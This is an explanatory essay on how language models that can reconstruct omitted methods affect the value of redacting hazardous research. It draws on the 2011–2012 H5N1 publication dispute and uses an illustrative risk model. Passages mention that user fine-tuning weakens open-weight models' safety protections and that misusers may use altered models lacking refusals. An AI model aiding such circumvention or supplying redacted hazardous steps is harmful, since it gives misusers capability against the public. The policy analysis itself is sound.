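# How capable AI readers change what counts as a hazardous disclosure

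## What makes a publication hazardous, and who is assumed to read it

Scientific journals, governments and companies sometimes hold back part of a research result because a reader could use it to do harm. A common compromise is to publish the finding and cut the methods. Biologists have argued over this practice since the early 2000s, mostly about experiments on viruses, and researchers in cryptography and artificial intelligence now face the same choice. Whoever cuts the methods is guessing that the reader could follow the missing steps but could not work them out. That guess is less safe now that readers can use language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to continue it and to answer questions. Suppose a journal removes the methods from a paper and a reader asks a model what they probably were. If the model answers well, the cut has inconvenienced honest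 researchers without stopping anyone, but if the answer is plausible and wrong, the cut may still prevent harm.

The best-known request to cut details from research papers came in late 2011, after two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible through the air between ferrets. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, writes that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might allow "direct misuse of the research by those with malevolent intent". In March 2012 the board reversed this and recommended full publication of revised versions. In its original request, the board specified the reader's motives but not the reader's skill, even though whether leaving out the details achieves anything depends on that skill.

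### Hazard, redaction and withholding

The standard definition of an information hazard comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. False information can also do a lot of damage, but the definition excludes it.

Bostrom classified these hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed and by their effect. He listed six forms: specific data, a general idea, attention drawn to something already known, a template for others to copy, a social signal, and a vivid presentation that stirs up harmful states of mind. The effects range from giving enemies useful information to spoiling surprises. He declined to estimate how serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so an editor can use the typology to identify a hazard but not to decide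 how to handle it.

Much of the information that worries editors comes from dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but with results that could also do harm. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council. The category is wide enough to include an ordinary discovery about how a medicine works, so governments try to mark off a smaller class "of concern" for closer review.

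An editor who finds a hazard can redact the paper, leaving out details that others need to repeat the result, or withhold the result entirely, so that outsiders may never learn it exists. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into a scoring system for the research organisation RAND. Researchers rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and a grid turns the two scores into advice. A likelihood of 3 with a consequence of 2 counts as intermediate risk, and the advice is to publish without the methodology or the sensitive datasets. At higher risk, only selected people with a need to know receive the results. At the top of the scale, the research does not go ahead.

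Redaction is the remedy for moderate hazards, and it remains current advice. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends criteria for redacting or delaying methodological details when the foreseeable harm outweighs the benefit of immediate release. But the likelihood score already includes a judgement about who might act on the paper. Atanda and colleagues warn that their grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. A change in what readers can do could therefore multiply a risk a hundredfold without changing its score.

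### Four things a text can disclose

Suppose a bakery has worked out how to make meringue without eggs. If it advertises the meringue in its window, it discloses that egg-free meringue is possible. If it mentions that the foam comes from the liquid in a tin of chickpeas, it discloses the idea. The weights and ratios are data. The order of the steps, the whipping time and the oven temperature make up the procedure.

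A publication can help a rival who had given up trying, even if it shows only that something can be done. Bostrom makes this point about the atomic bomb, arguing that a demonstration makes others more likely to succeed in repeating it. He also says that the general idea of using fission may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". He classes both a weapon's blueprint and a pathogen's genetic sequence as data. For decisions about publication, it helps to separate instructions from data, because a journal can print a dataset and cut the protocol, or do the reverse, and the two cuts hinder different readers.

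Two recent disclosures in cryptography differed in how much they revealed. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, disclosed that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US government's newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, so readers learned that such weaknesses could be found but little about how. In late July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two other attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system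 in use, so a hostile reader had far less to gain from the details.

A typical redaction removes some of the procedure, and sometimes the data, but leaves in print the idea and the fact that it can work. The protection comes from the difficulty of turning the idea into a working procedure, and that difficulty depends on who is trying to do it.

### The assumed reader

Suppose the bakery prints its meringue recipe but omits the oven temperature. A child who reads it is stuck, and may not notice that a number is missing. A cook knows that meringue dries out slowly in a cool oven, guesses about 100°C, and gets it right by the second tray. A language model has learned from many recipes and offers the child the same guess within seconds, so the omission no longer stops the child. The model still cannot see that this particular oven runs hot or feel when the shell is dry. That takes tacit knowledge,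 which people gain by practice and can hardly write down.

The assumed reader is the person or system whose skill a rule-maker or editor has in mind when judging what a text makes possible. Patent law names this reader, the "skilled person", in its test of whether a disclosure is sufficient (enablement). Rules about dangerous research mostly leave the reader implied, although the hazard can change completely depending on who the reader is. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) give two extremes in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*: even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state can build a nuclear weapon, while a single person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software.

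Some reviewers, such as those using the RAND form, require researchers to name the actors who could exploit their findings. Journals find it harder to identify these actors. The US National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records a workshop at which a participant asked whether knowing the likely malicious actor would help decide what to release. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University answered that the actor could be an individual or a state, and that resources, equipment and motivation all matter. Valda Vinson of *Science* replied that publishers are not best placed to identify such actors. She said journals consult several experts in borderline cases, but "we don't really have a good general solution".

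Neither answer covers a novice reader who has a language model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in bioscience could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks when they used language models. According to its impact statement, a general-purpose model can now supply expertise that used to be a natural barrier to hazardous experiments. The tasks did not involve laboratory work, so the result concerns only the knowledge and planning parts of that barrier. The paper is itself redacted, giving aggregate results without operational detail, and it describes its own finding as a possible attention hazard.

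### What a model does with a paper

A language model on its own can recall and infer. It becomes an agent when it is connected to tools and left to take a series of steps towards a goal. An agent can also search for information, write and run programs, and use the results to correct itself. Reconstruction means supplying what a published text leaves out, by any of these means.

An AI model can recall details from its training data, so cutting a detail from one paper does little to withhold it if the model also learned it from textbooks or other articles. Cutting it after publication does even less. At the National Academies workshop, Steinn Sigurðsson of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, said that anything on the site can immediately be copied, archived and used by AI. The archive can revise or remove a paper, but "the content is forever", and a removal may draw attention to what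 was removed.

With search, a model can also read texts it was never trained on, and far more of them than any person would attempt. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes how the group, which tracks AI development, catalogued AI models in biology, starting from roughly 34,000 candidate papers. One language model screened titles and abstracts, answering yes, no or maybe. The remaining papers were screened again on their full text, and another model then extracted facts such as each system's size, training data and safeguards. People reviewed only 72 of the 1,196 systems in the final database in detail. This project was benign, but it shows that a hazardous detail no longer gets some protection from being buried in more text than anyone would read.

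When a paper leaves out its methods, a model can propose ones that fit the published results, the materials and the usual practice of the field. A proposal that fits may still be wrong, so its usefulness depends largely on whether anyone can check it easily. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) makes this distinction between the two July attacks. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed and has no such simple test. A formal proof that a computer can verify helps, but human experts often have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

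The effectiveness of redaction also depends on how a guess at the missing detail can be tested. If a program can test it, an AI agent can discard its own wrong guesses and needs only one of its attempts to be right. But when the test is a laboratory experiment, the reader is left with several plausible candidates and has to run the experiments to choose between them.

### Models that learn from sequences

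Biological design models are a different kind of reader, if they count as readers at all. Most are trained on databases of protein sequences, molecular structures or genomes, not on methods sections, and they produce biological designs or predictions instead of the prose a language model produces. A user might specify a site on a protein and receive an amino-acid sequence that should fold into something that binds there.

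Biology-specific AI models tend to be smaller and easier to obtain. Most of those in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and even the largest are smaller than the leading language models. Universities produce most of them. About 58% come with public code for running them, and about 23% are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's supervision.

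At the National Academies workshop, Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology stressed that such tools produce hypotheses on a computer, which somebody still has to filter, make and test. She judged in 2025 that the tools still could not do complex tasks because suitable data did not exist. Epoch AI also sees data, more than computing power, as the main constraint.

Cutting a paper's prose therefore makes no difference for these models, though releasing its dataset may make a large one. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) argues for this reason that controls on data may be among the most effective ways to slow the spread of worrying biological capabilities. Stuart had raised two doubts about releasing a model while holding back certain data: the model becomes less useful for developing countermeasures, and a determined actor could retrain it on a different dataset.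 Her second doubt is strong where equivalent data are already public. It is weaker for newly created data with no substitute, and the governance scheme in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* is meant for new data.

The two kinds of model are also used together. Epoch AI's catalogue has a category for research agents that operate biological design tools, so a single user may have one system that reads the paper and another trained on the data.

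### Favouring defenders over attackers

US policy long treated fundamental research as either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 presidential directive left editors no room for redaction unless the government invoked export controls. Lewis and colleagues object to the idea of a scale running from openness to secrecy. They argue that biological information does not divide into safe and dangerous, and that much of it adds a small step to what is already public. Both openness and secrecy can also backfire. Western powers led Japan to conclude that biological weapons were useful by publicly renouncing them in the Geneva protocols. Secrecy can keep people from learning about a danger they would have prepared for.

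Lewis and colleagues propose disclosing information in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones. The right choice depends on who the bad actors are. If they are few and sophisticated, hazardous information that is easy to discover can be shared widely, because they already know it or soon will, and defenders benefit. If they are many and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight is risky, since it removes an obstacle that would have stopped most of them. Lewis and colleagues add that a dangerous project often needs several pieces of information, and that the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous.

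Capable models change this reasoning in two ways. If a model can supply a detail, the many unskilled actors can get it anyway, as the few skilled ones already could, so omitting it mostly burdens honest researchers. If the model cannot supply it, omitting it may matter more than before, because the surrounding steps have become easier. Some of the partial measures that Lewis and colleagues mention also look weaker now. One was to use jargon that only professionals understand, but a language model will explain jargon to anyone who asks.

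The principle also applies outside biology. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, publishes its measurements but withholds its templates for generating content. The stated reason is that defenders need the numbers to set priorities, while manipulators can already buy the know-how or observe it. This is a good argument for releasing the measurements, but it gives less reason to expect much from withholding the templates, since by the same account manipulators can buy substitutes.

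## Measuring what a redaction removes

The hazard of a disclosure depends on how much better readers do with the text than without it. Lewis and colleagues state that information in biology is highly risky only if it adds a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". Writing this comparison as a sum also shows how much of the hazard a redaction removes.

Sort the readers into kinds, such as people working alone and people using a particular AI model. For each kind, let p₀ be the chance of succeeding at the harmful task with no paper, p₁ the chance with the redacted paper, and p₂ the chance with the full paper. Let n be the number of readers of that kind who would try to misuse the paper, and h the harm that one success would cause. Then, adding over all kinds of reader:

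hazard of the full paper = sum of n × h × (p₂ − p₀)

value of the redaction = sum of n × h × (p₂ − p₁)

The difference between the two is the hazard that remains in the redacted paper, which only withholding removes. The sums simplify by treating n as fixed, though a dramatic paper or a conspicuous redaction may attract misusers.

### Four invented readers

The numbers in this table are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a real paper.

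| Reader | No paper | Redacted paper | Full paper | Rise from the full paper | Part the redaction prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with no model | 1% | 2% | 10% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Person whose model fills gaps | 2% | 9% | 10% | 8 points | 1 point |
| Person whose model needs no paper | 9% | 10% | 10% | 1 point | 0 points |
| Person whose model follows full instructions well but cannot fill gaps | 1% | 2% | 30% | 29 points | 28 points |

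Redaction was designed for readers without an AI model. For them, the full paper adds nine points of hazard. The redacted version reveals only the idea, which adds one point, and holds back the other eight. For a reader whose model can fill the gaps, the full paper adds eight points, about as many as before, but redaction prevents only one of them. Withholding the paper would prevent all eight, because this model still needs the idea to start from. If the reader's model needs no paper, the editor's decision makes almost no difference.

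The last reader has a model that can explain each step of a complete set of instructions and help when something goes wrong, but cannot work out a missing step. The full paper is three times as useful to this reader as to the person with no model, while the redacted paper is no more useful. Redaction therefore prevents 28 points of harm instead of 8. A more capable reader can raise or lower the value of redaction, depending on whether the new capability lies more in following instructions or in filling gaps.

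Some readers have an AI model that can fill the gaps a redaction leaves, and others don't. Suppose 100 people would try to misuse a paper, and 10 of them have such a model. The full paper then causes 8.9 extra successes on average, and redaction prevents 7.3 of them. If 90 have one instead, the full paper causes 8.1 extra successes, but redaction prevents only 1.7. An editor who looked only at how dangerous the full paper was would miss that the expected number of successes with the redacted paper in print had risen from 2.7 to 8.3.

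### The readers who gain most

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) made a similar comparison for AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They ask whether an attacker would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from other attackers. This "counterfactual possession" corresponds to p₀. They also ask whether the attacker could understand and use the publication, which governs p₂. They place the people who gain most from a publication in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves.

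A redaction makes no difference to someone whose model needs no paper, or to someone who could not follow the full paper. It matters only for readers in between. This picture puts capability on a single scale, which is fair for human experts, because a chemist who can follow a difficult protocol can usually also guess a missing temperature. A reader with a language model may be strong at one of these skills and weak at the other, and the value of a redaction depends on that difference.

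Shevlane and Dafoe come close to this point in an appendix, where they assign each part of a publication a zone according to whom it helps. A strong scientific insight mostly helps very capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less capable groups, because the most capable can rebuild it from the paper. Trained model weights help people who cannot afford the training. A researcher who publishes the insight but withholds the code therefore hinders less capable attackers, but only until they too can rebuild the code.

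OpenAI tried a partial release of this kind in 2019. It feared that people would use its language model GPT-2 to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news, so it delayed releasing the weights of the larger versions. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version. They wanted to show that an attacker could do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond to this sort of argument that one should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The students had shown that p₁ was high for people with their skills and resources, but most people in 2019 had neither. AI assistance weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's response wherever it gives many more people the students' skills, though those people would still have to pay for computing power.

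### Compared with what?

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. On a strict counterfactual measure this is a good defence, because the other group's expected publication raises p₀ and so reduces the hazard. Shevlane and Dafoe reject it because, if every group reasons this way, every group publishes. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

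Capable models create the same difficulty on a larger scale. An editor whose readers already have a 9% chance of success can truthfully say that the paper adds one percentage point, and so can the next editor. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem in the release of AI models, where a developer can compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI or with one that already contains the riskiest models available. With the second baseline, each release may look like a small step while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Some companies have written a version of this into their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, these companies may relax their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker protections.

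A journal could excuse itself by saying that its paper adds little because models already know the method, while an AI company could say that its model adds little because the method is in print. Both may be right about their own step, but the reader still has a 10% chance of success. An editor should write down both the rise in that chance, to decide whether to make a particular cut, and its level, to decide whether somebody needs to act at all.

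Even rough values for the level are hard to get. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made a calculation of much the same form for AI assistance instead of a paper. His model estimates the risk that an individual, or a group of up to five, deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of education by the shares who could do it, would escape detection and would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attack spreads and the deaths that would follow. He estimates that, without further safeguards, future AI systems that help with both the laboratory work and the operational planning would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, and the expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

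The number of people able to do the technical work rises about elevenfold, but the annual chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti expects most of the newly able people to be much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. His range for the annual chance with AI assistance is 0.15% to 13%. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave similar medians, also with wide ranges.

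Such uncertainty would make any estimate of the lives saved by one redaction unreliable. Comparing two versions of the same paper is easier. For a single kind of reader, the number of misusers and the harm are the same for both versions, so the share of the hazard that a cut prevents depends only on the three chances of success. Researchers can estimate those chances with harmless methods.

### The argument against redaction

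The case that redaction has stopped working rests on four premises:

1. A redaction lowers risk only if the reader cannot restore what it leaves out.
2. Capable models can restore it.
3. People who would misuse it have such models, without effective refusals.
4. The missing text was the real obstacle.

If all four are true, redaction used to protect people and no longer does.

A redaction can help even when the reader is able to restore the missing step, because restoring it takes time and money and introduces errors. Each extra attempt uses up materials and gives other people another chance to notice, and some would-be misusers will give up. In the table, this effect is the one point that redaction still prevents when the model fills gaps. It could be much larger where each attempt is expensive. To measure it, researchers could give matched groups the redacted and full versions of a harmless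 method and compare how often each group succeeds and how long it takes, since finding that somebody eventually restored the step would not be enough.

An editor might respond to better models by cutting more from a paper. *RedacBench* (2026) tests how well language models redact sensitive text, using 514 human-written texts and 187 security policies that specify what to protect. More advanced models and strategies protected the information better but often made the text significantly less useful. The texts are not laboratory protocols, so the result only indicates that the trade-off exists, but a journal that cuts enough to stop a model from inferring the missing details may be left with a paper hardly worth publishing.

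Some evidence already supports the claim that models can restore what a redaction removes. In *Structural Persistence Despite Sequence Redaction*, a protein model given sequences with up to 85% of their content masked could still generate sequences that fold into nearly identical shapes. The test used knotted proteins, which need a precise arrangement in space. The claim's main weakness is that a matching shape does not prove that the new protein works like the original. If a restoration is wrong, the readers who most need a model's help are the least able to notice.

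Such errors protect less where the reader can easily test each guess. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains why secrecy works better for armies than for software. A hidden defence is most useful against a first attack. It loses much of its value when attackers can probe it repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can with firewalls and encryption. A fair test of how well a model restores redacted details would use harmless papers too new for it to have seen. It would measure how often the model's first few guesses were right, whether its confidence predicted which were right, and the effort and expense of checking them.

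The third premise is that misusers have access to these models without refusals that reliably stop them from answering. For open-weight models this is often true. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that further training by users can weaken a model's safety protections. But the model that can restore a difficult step may not be one that will do so for a malicious stranger. If the best models refuse and their developers watch for misuse, a misuser has to use a weaker one. The argument needs a single model that both can and will restore the step, so researchers should run the restoration tests on models that misusers can get, because results from a laboratory's unreleased system would reveal little about those models.

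This objection may hold only for a while, since a published paper stays available while the freely available models improve. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, list "information vulnerable to future advances" as a separate hazard. Their example is a virus's genome that scientists put online before DNA synthesis became cheap. A redacted paper is vulnerable in the same way, because p₁ can rise for years after publication, when it is too late to cut more. Redaction may still be worthwhile if a few years' delay gives defenders time to prepare, but an editor who relies on it for longer is predicting how AI will develop.

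Critics of AI alarm most dispute the last premise, that the missing text was the real obstacle. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) argues that access to information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that intervening further downstream may be more effective. It proposes assessing misuse in six steps, in this order: the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, what a model adds to the risk, how easily society could defend against that addition, and what remains uncertain. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it checked were incomplete by this standard. They had not established any added risk, though their conclusions could still be right.

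A recent experiment partly supports the objection. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested a model before release by asking people with little scientific training to write attack plans. One group had only public tools such as a search engine, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The instructions sometimes earned ratings equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools in only one of four domains. Expert-level text did not reliably produce a much better plan, and even a good plan is a long way from success in a laboratory.

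This objection is a reason to worry less about the paper, but it gives no reason to trust the redaction. If the text was never the obstacle, then p₂ is close to p₀, and cutting the text never protected anyone much, with or without AI.

A model can also change which obstacle stops people. The experts Righetti interviewed mostly denied that any single technical barrier blocks all attempts. They described layers of barriers, and removing several can raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If a model removes the need for skill and planning, the missing text may become the main obstacle, as it is for the reader whose model follows instructions but cannot fill gaps. To test whether a model removes those other obstacles, researchers would give people the full text of a harmless but demanding procedure, with and without a model, and record where they fail. If most people with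 a model succeed with the full text and fail with the redacted one, the missing text is the obstacle and the redaction is worth keeping.

These objections narrow the argument to cases where a freely available model can restore the redacted step and the reader can check it with little effort. In those cases, redaction has lost most of its value. Such cases are common in software but less common in laboratory biology.

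### Honest readers and defenders

A redaction also hinders honest scientists who want to repeat and build on the work, but models may reduce this harm as well as the protection. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research group has a 60% chance of repeating a result from the full paper and a 20% chance from the redacted one. The redaction lowers the group's chance by 40 percentage points. With a model that fills gaps, the group's chance from the redacted paper might be 50%, a drop of only 10 points. A redaction weakened by such models may therefore still be worth making, because it also does less harm to honest research.

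The value of a redaction then depends on whether honest readers restore the missing steps more successfully than misusers do. Honest readers have some advantages, since they can test a guess in a proper laboratory, consult colleagues who have done similar work, and write to the authors. But AI refusals may put them at a disadvantage, because a scientist who uses a closely supervised model may get no answer to a question that a misuser's altered open-weight model answers at once.

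A restored method is also a poor substitute for the original when checking a claim, because if the repeat fails, nobody knows whether the original result or the guessed method was wrong. Some missing material cannot be inferred at all. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes an analysis of the fingerprint system that the United States used to keep known terrorists from entering through legal channels. Two researchers took performance figures for fingerprint readers from a government website and found a weakness that terrorists could exploit and that the programme's managers had never considered. They then worked out a remedy that held even against someone who knew how the system operated. The researchers could not have done this without the published measurements, which a model could not have supplied by reasoning.

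Shapiro and Siegel criticise the habit of judging information by how many "cognitive steps" a terrorist must take to exploit it, because this considers only the attacker's search. In their model, government and terrorists search for weaknesses at the same time, and releasing information speeds up both searches. Release is often the better choice when the wider society can make more use of the information than the terrorists can. By the same logic, an AI model that shortens the search for everyone favours whichever side can act on what it finds, which need not be the attackers.

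Shevlane and Dafoe put more weight on that ability to act. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and said that no simple, fully effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against. AI misuse often exploits social habits that people cannot easily change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with computer security research. They leave out the other benefits of science, so their conclusion alone does not settle whether to publish.

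The disagreement with Shapiro and Siegel is smaller than it looks, since both pairs compare what attackers and defenders gain. They lean toward different conclusions largely because they have different defenders in mind. A model that restores missing steps could greatly help a defender whose main difficulty is finding the remedy. It would have helped the owners of those buildings much less, because they already knew the remedy and would still have had to replace the locks.

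## What happened when journals withheld biological details

In December 2011, the US government asked for cuts to two papers on H5N1 bird flu. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, but no journal printed a redacted version, and six months later anyone could read both in full. The dispute is good evidence of what happens when officials try to arrange a redaction, but not of how a redaction affects someone who wants to misuse the research. A smaller case from 2013 comes closer to testing that, because a journal printed two papers on a toxin without its genetic sequence.

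### From submission to publication

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced his group's result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011 and then submitted it to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment and submitted his work to *Nature*. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Until these experiments, scientists did not know whether it could become transmissible between mammals.

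The US government, which had funded both groups, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to read the manuscripts. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements that followed. On 20 December the National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the board's nonbinding advice to print the general conclusions without "the methodological and other details that could enable replication of the experiments". These details were the laboratory methods and the data showing which genetic changes the viruses carried. NIH added that the government was working on a way to give the full information to people with a legitimate need for it.

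In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers paused this kind of experiment, at first for 60 days. At the end of the month the board's members defended their advice in *Science*. They called their unanimous recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and compared their position with that of physicists facing nuclear weapons research in the 1940s.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. Under tight security, they read the full and redacted versions of the two papers and heard from the researchers. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these papers because health agencies needed the findings urgently. They preferred full publication after a public explanation of the work and a safety review.

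The board met again on 29 and 30 March, now with revised manuscripts, a classified briefing and unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for *Nature* to print Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for *Science* to print the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification. The US health secretary and the director of NIH accepted this advice in April. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June.

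The majority judged that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They added that Fouchier should leave out any information that would, so they had not decided that redaction was pointless. The six who voted against thought his paper already contained such information. Because the two camps disagreed about what the paper described, the vote does not show how many members believed redaction could work.

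It is also unclear how much the authors had changed. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, infers that the revisions were slight, mostly to wording and emphasis. One board member alleged that NIH had picked speakers who favoured publication.

### Why officials could not make the cut

By December 2011, it was late to start removing details from the papers. Fouchier had spoken at a conference in Malta three months earlier, and Michael Tu of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies wrote in 2012 that many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. Tu quotes Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted to stop such experiments altogether and called controls on publication "utterly futile". The argument that controls were futile is stronger for colleagues who had heard the details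 than for a stranger with no contacts in flu research, who had only the conference reports and would probably still have learned a good deal from the methods section.

Under the board's plan, giving approved readers the full text was harder than withholding it from everyone else, because the government had no system for checking applicants and sending it to them. John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, told a critic in Congress that the board had never before advised against publishing information from a paper, so nobody had needed such a system. Participants in the WHO meeting listed the unresolved questions: who would qualify, which organisation would decide, how to deliver the text securely, and whether recipients could keep it confidential. They saw no way to set up such a system quickly across many countries.

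Existing US policy also had no provision for sharing a text only with approved flu scientists around the world, because the 1985 directive required fundamental research to be either open or classified. Tu expected that hundreds of people would have received such a text. Without a working system for distributing it, redaction would have kept the details from health laboratories as well. At the end of March, the board was still urging the government to build that system.

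The board could only advise. *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, a 2017 National Academies report, pointed out that the board had no legal power to restrict information. The US constitution also limits the government's power to do so, though less so when the government has paid for the research. Editors had ignored milder advice before. In 2005 the board approved a paper on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus but suggested changes to the text, and *Science* printed it without them.

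Between 2005 and 2012 the board reviewed six manuscripts. After the H5N1 dispute, a new charter removed its task of reviewing particular experiments, and later US policy moved more of the scrutiny to the funding stage. Journals rarely face the problem. The American Society for Microbiology told the committee that about 0.04% of the manuscripts its journals receive each year mention agents covered by US policy on dual-use research of concern, and that it had rejected none of them solely on those grounds.

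### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government wanted to assess the risk for itself, and its only legal means of doing so was a 2009 European regulation that requires a licence to export certain goods and technical information. The regulation is meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it exempts basic scientific research and anything already in the public domain. Officials decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export and that neither exemption applied.

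Fouchier at first refused to apply for an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April and had the licence three days later. The responsible minister's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (Tweede Kamer, 2012), mentions the American board's favourable advice as one of the considerations, so the Dutch review was not wholly independent of the American one.

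Erasmus then went to court over the principle. In Charatsis's account, Fouchier argued that his work was basic research, that his methods and the mutations were already in the published literature, and that his group had only used public information systematically. The government replied that the steps and results could be new even when the methods were familiar. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. It held that showing how a flu strain could become transmissible in mammals was a practical goal, and that the group's choices had led to something new. The judges accepted that licensing could delay science, but put weapons control first.

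If Fouchier was right, redaction would have hidden little from anyone able to combine the public sources. If the government was right, combining them took choices that nobody had made before, and redaction would have hidden those choices. In Charatsis's account, neither the parties nor the judges considered how skilled a reader would have to be to make the same choices alone. A language model that has read the same literature weakens the government's position only if it can also choose well among the possibilities.

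In mid-2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding the matter. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so he had nothing to gain from an appeal, and the lower court should never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, explained the result in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He said those involved commonly thought that a scientist in the same position would still have to apply for a licence.

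Export law is poorly suited to publication. A licensing officer normally asks who will receive the goods and in which country, but a journal can have readers in any country. Van der Bruggen thought a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although people abroad could read it within minutes. The number of papers is another difficulty. Charatsis cites an estimate by the European Society for Virology that Dutch scientists alone publish about 100 papers a year with information on the listed pathogens.

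The European Society for Virology (2015) also blamed the licence for the seven weeks between Kawaoka's publication and Fouchier's. The licence is probably only part of the explanation, because Fouchier had it five days before Kawaoka's paper appeared, and the American board had asked him, but not Kawaoka, for further clarifications.

### Did health laboratories need the data?

The director of NIH accepted the board's second recommendation on the grounds that the revised papers did not appear to enable direct misuse and could aid flu surveillance, the monitoring of viruses circulating in birds, other animals and people. Most of the board expected that knowing the mutations could help laboratories judge which wild strains were dangerous, and that governments could choose and stock vaccines accordingly.

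The six dissenters doubted this. Viruses in nature might not follow the path they had taken in the laboratory, and focusing on the published mutations could distract from more important ones. They also thought surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They accepted that the data might help eventually, but not soon. Neither side could cite an outbreak that the data had helped to catch, because the laboratories did not yet have the data. The harm to public health from a few months' delay is therefore uncertain, and on the dissenters' view it was close to zero.

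Withholding the details also risked weakening flu surveillance. Under a 2011 WHO agreement, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate are expected to share samples, and those who receive the samples are expected to share the benefits. The board's majority worried that the United States would seem to be keeping useful health information from the rest of the world, including the places where people were catching the virus. If those countries had stopped sending samples in response, surveillance would have suffered whether or not the mutations were useful.

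### Who was supposed to be reading

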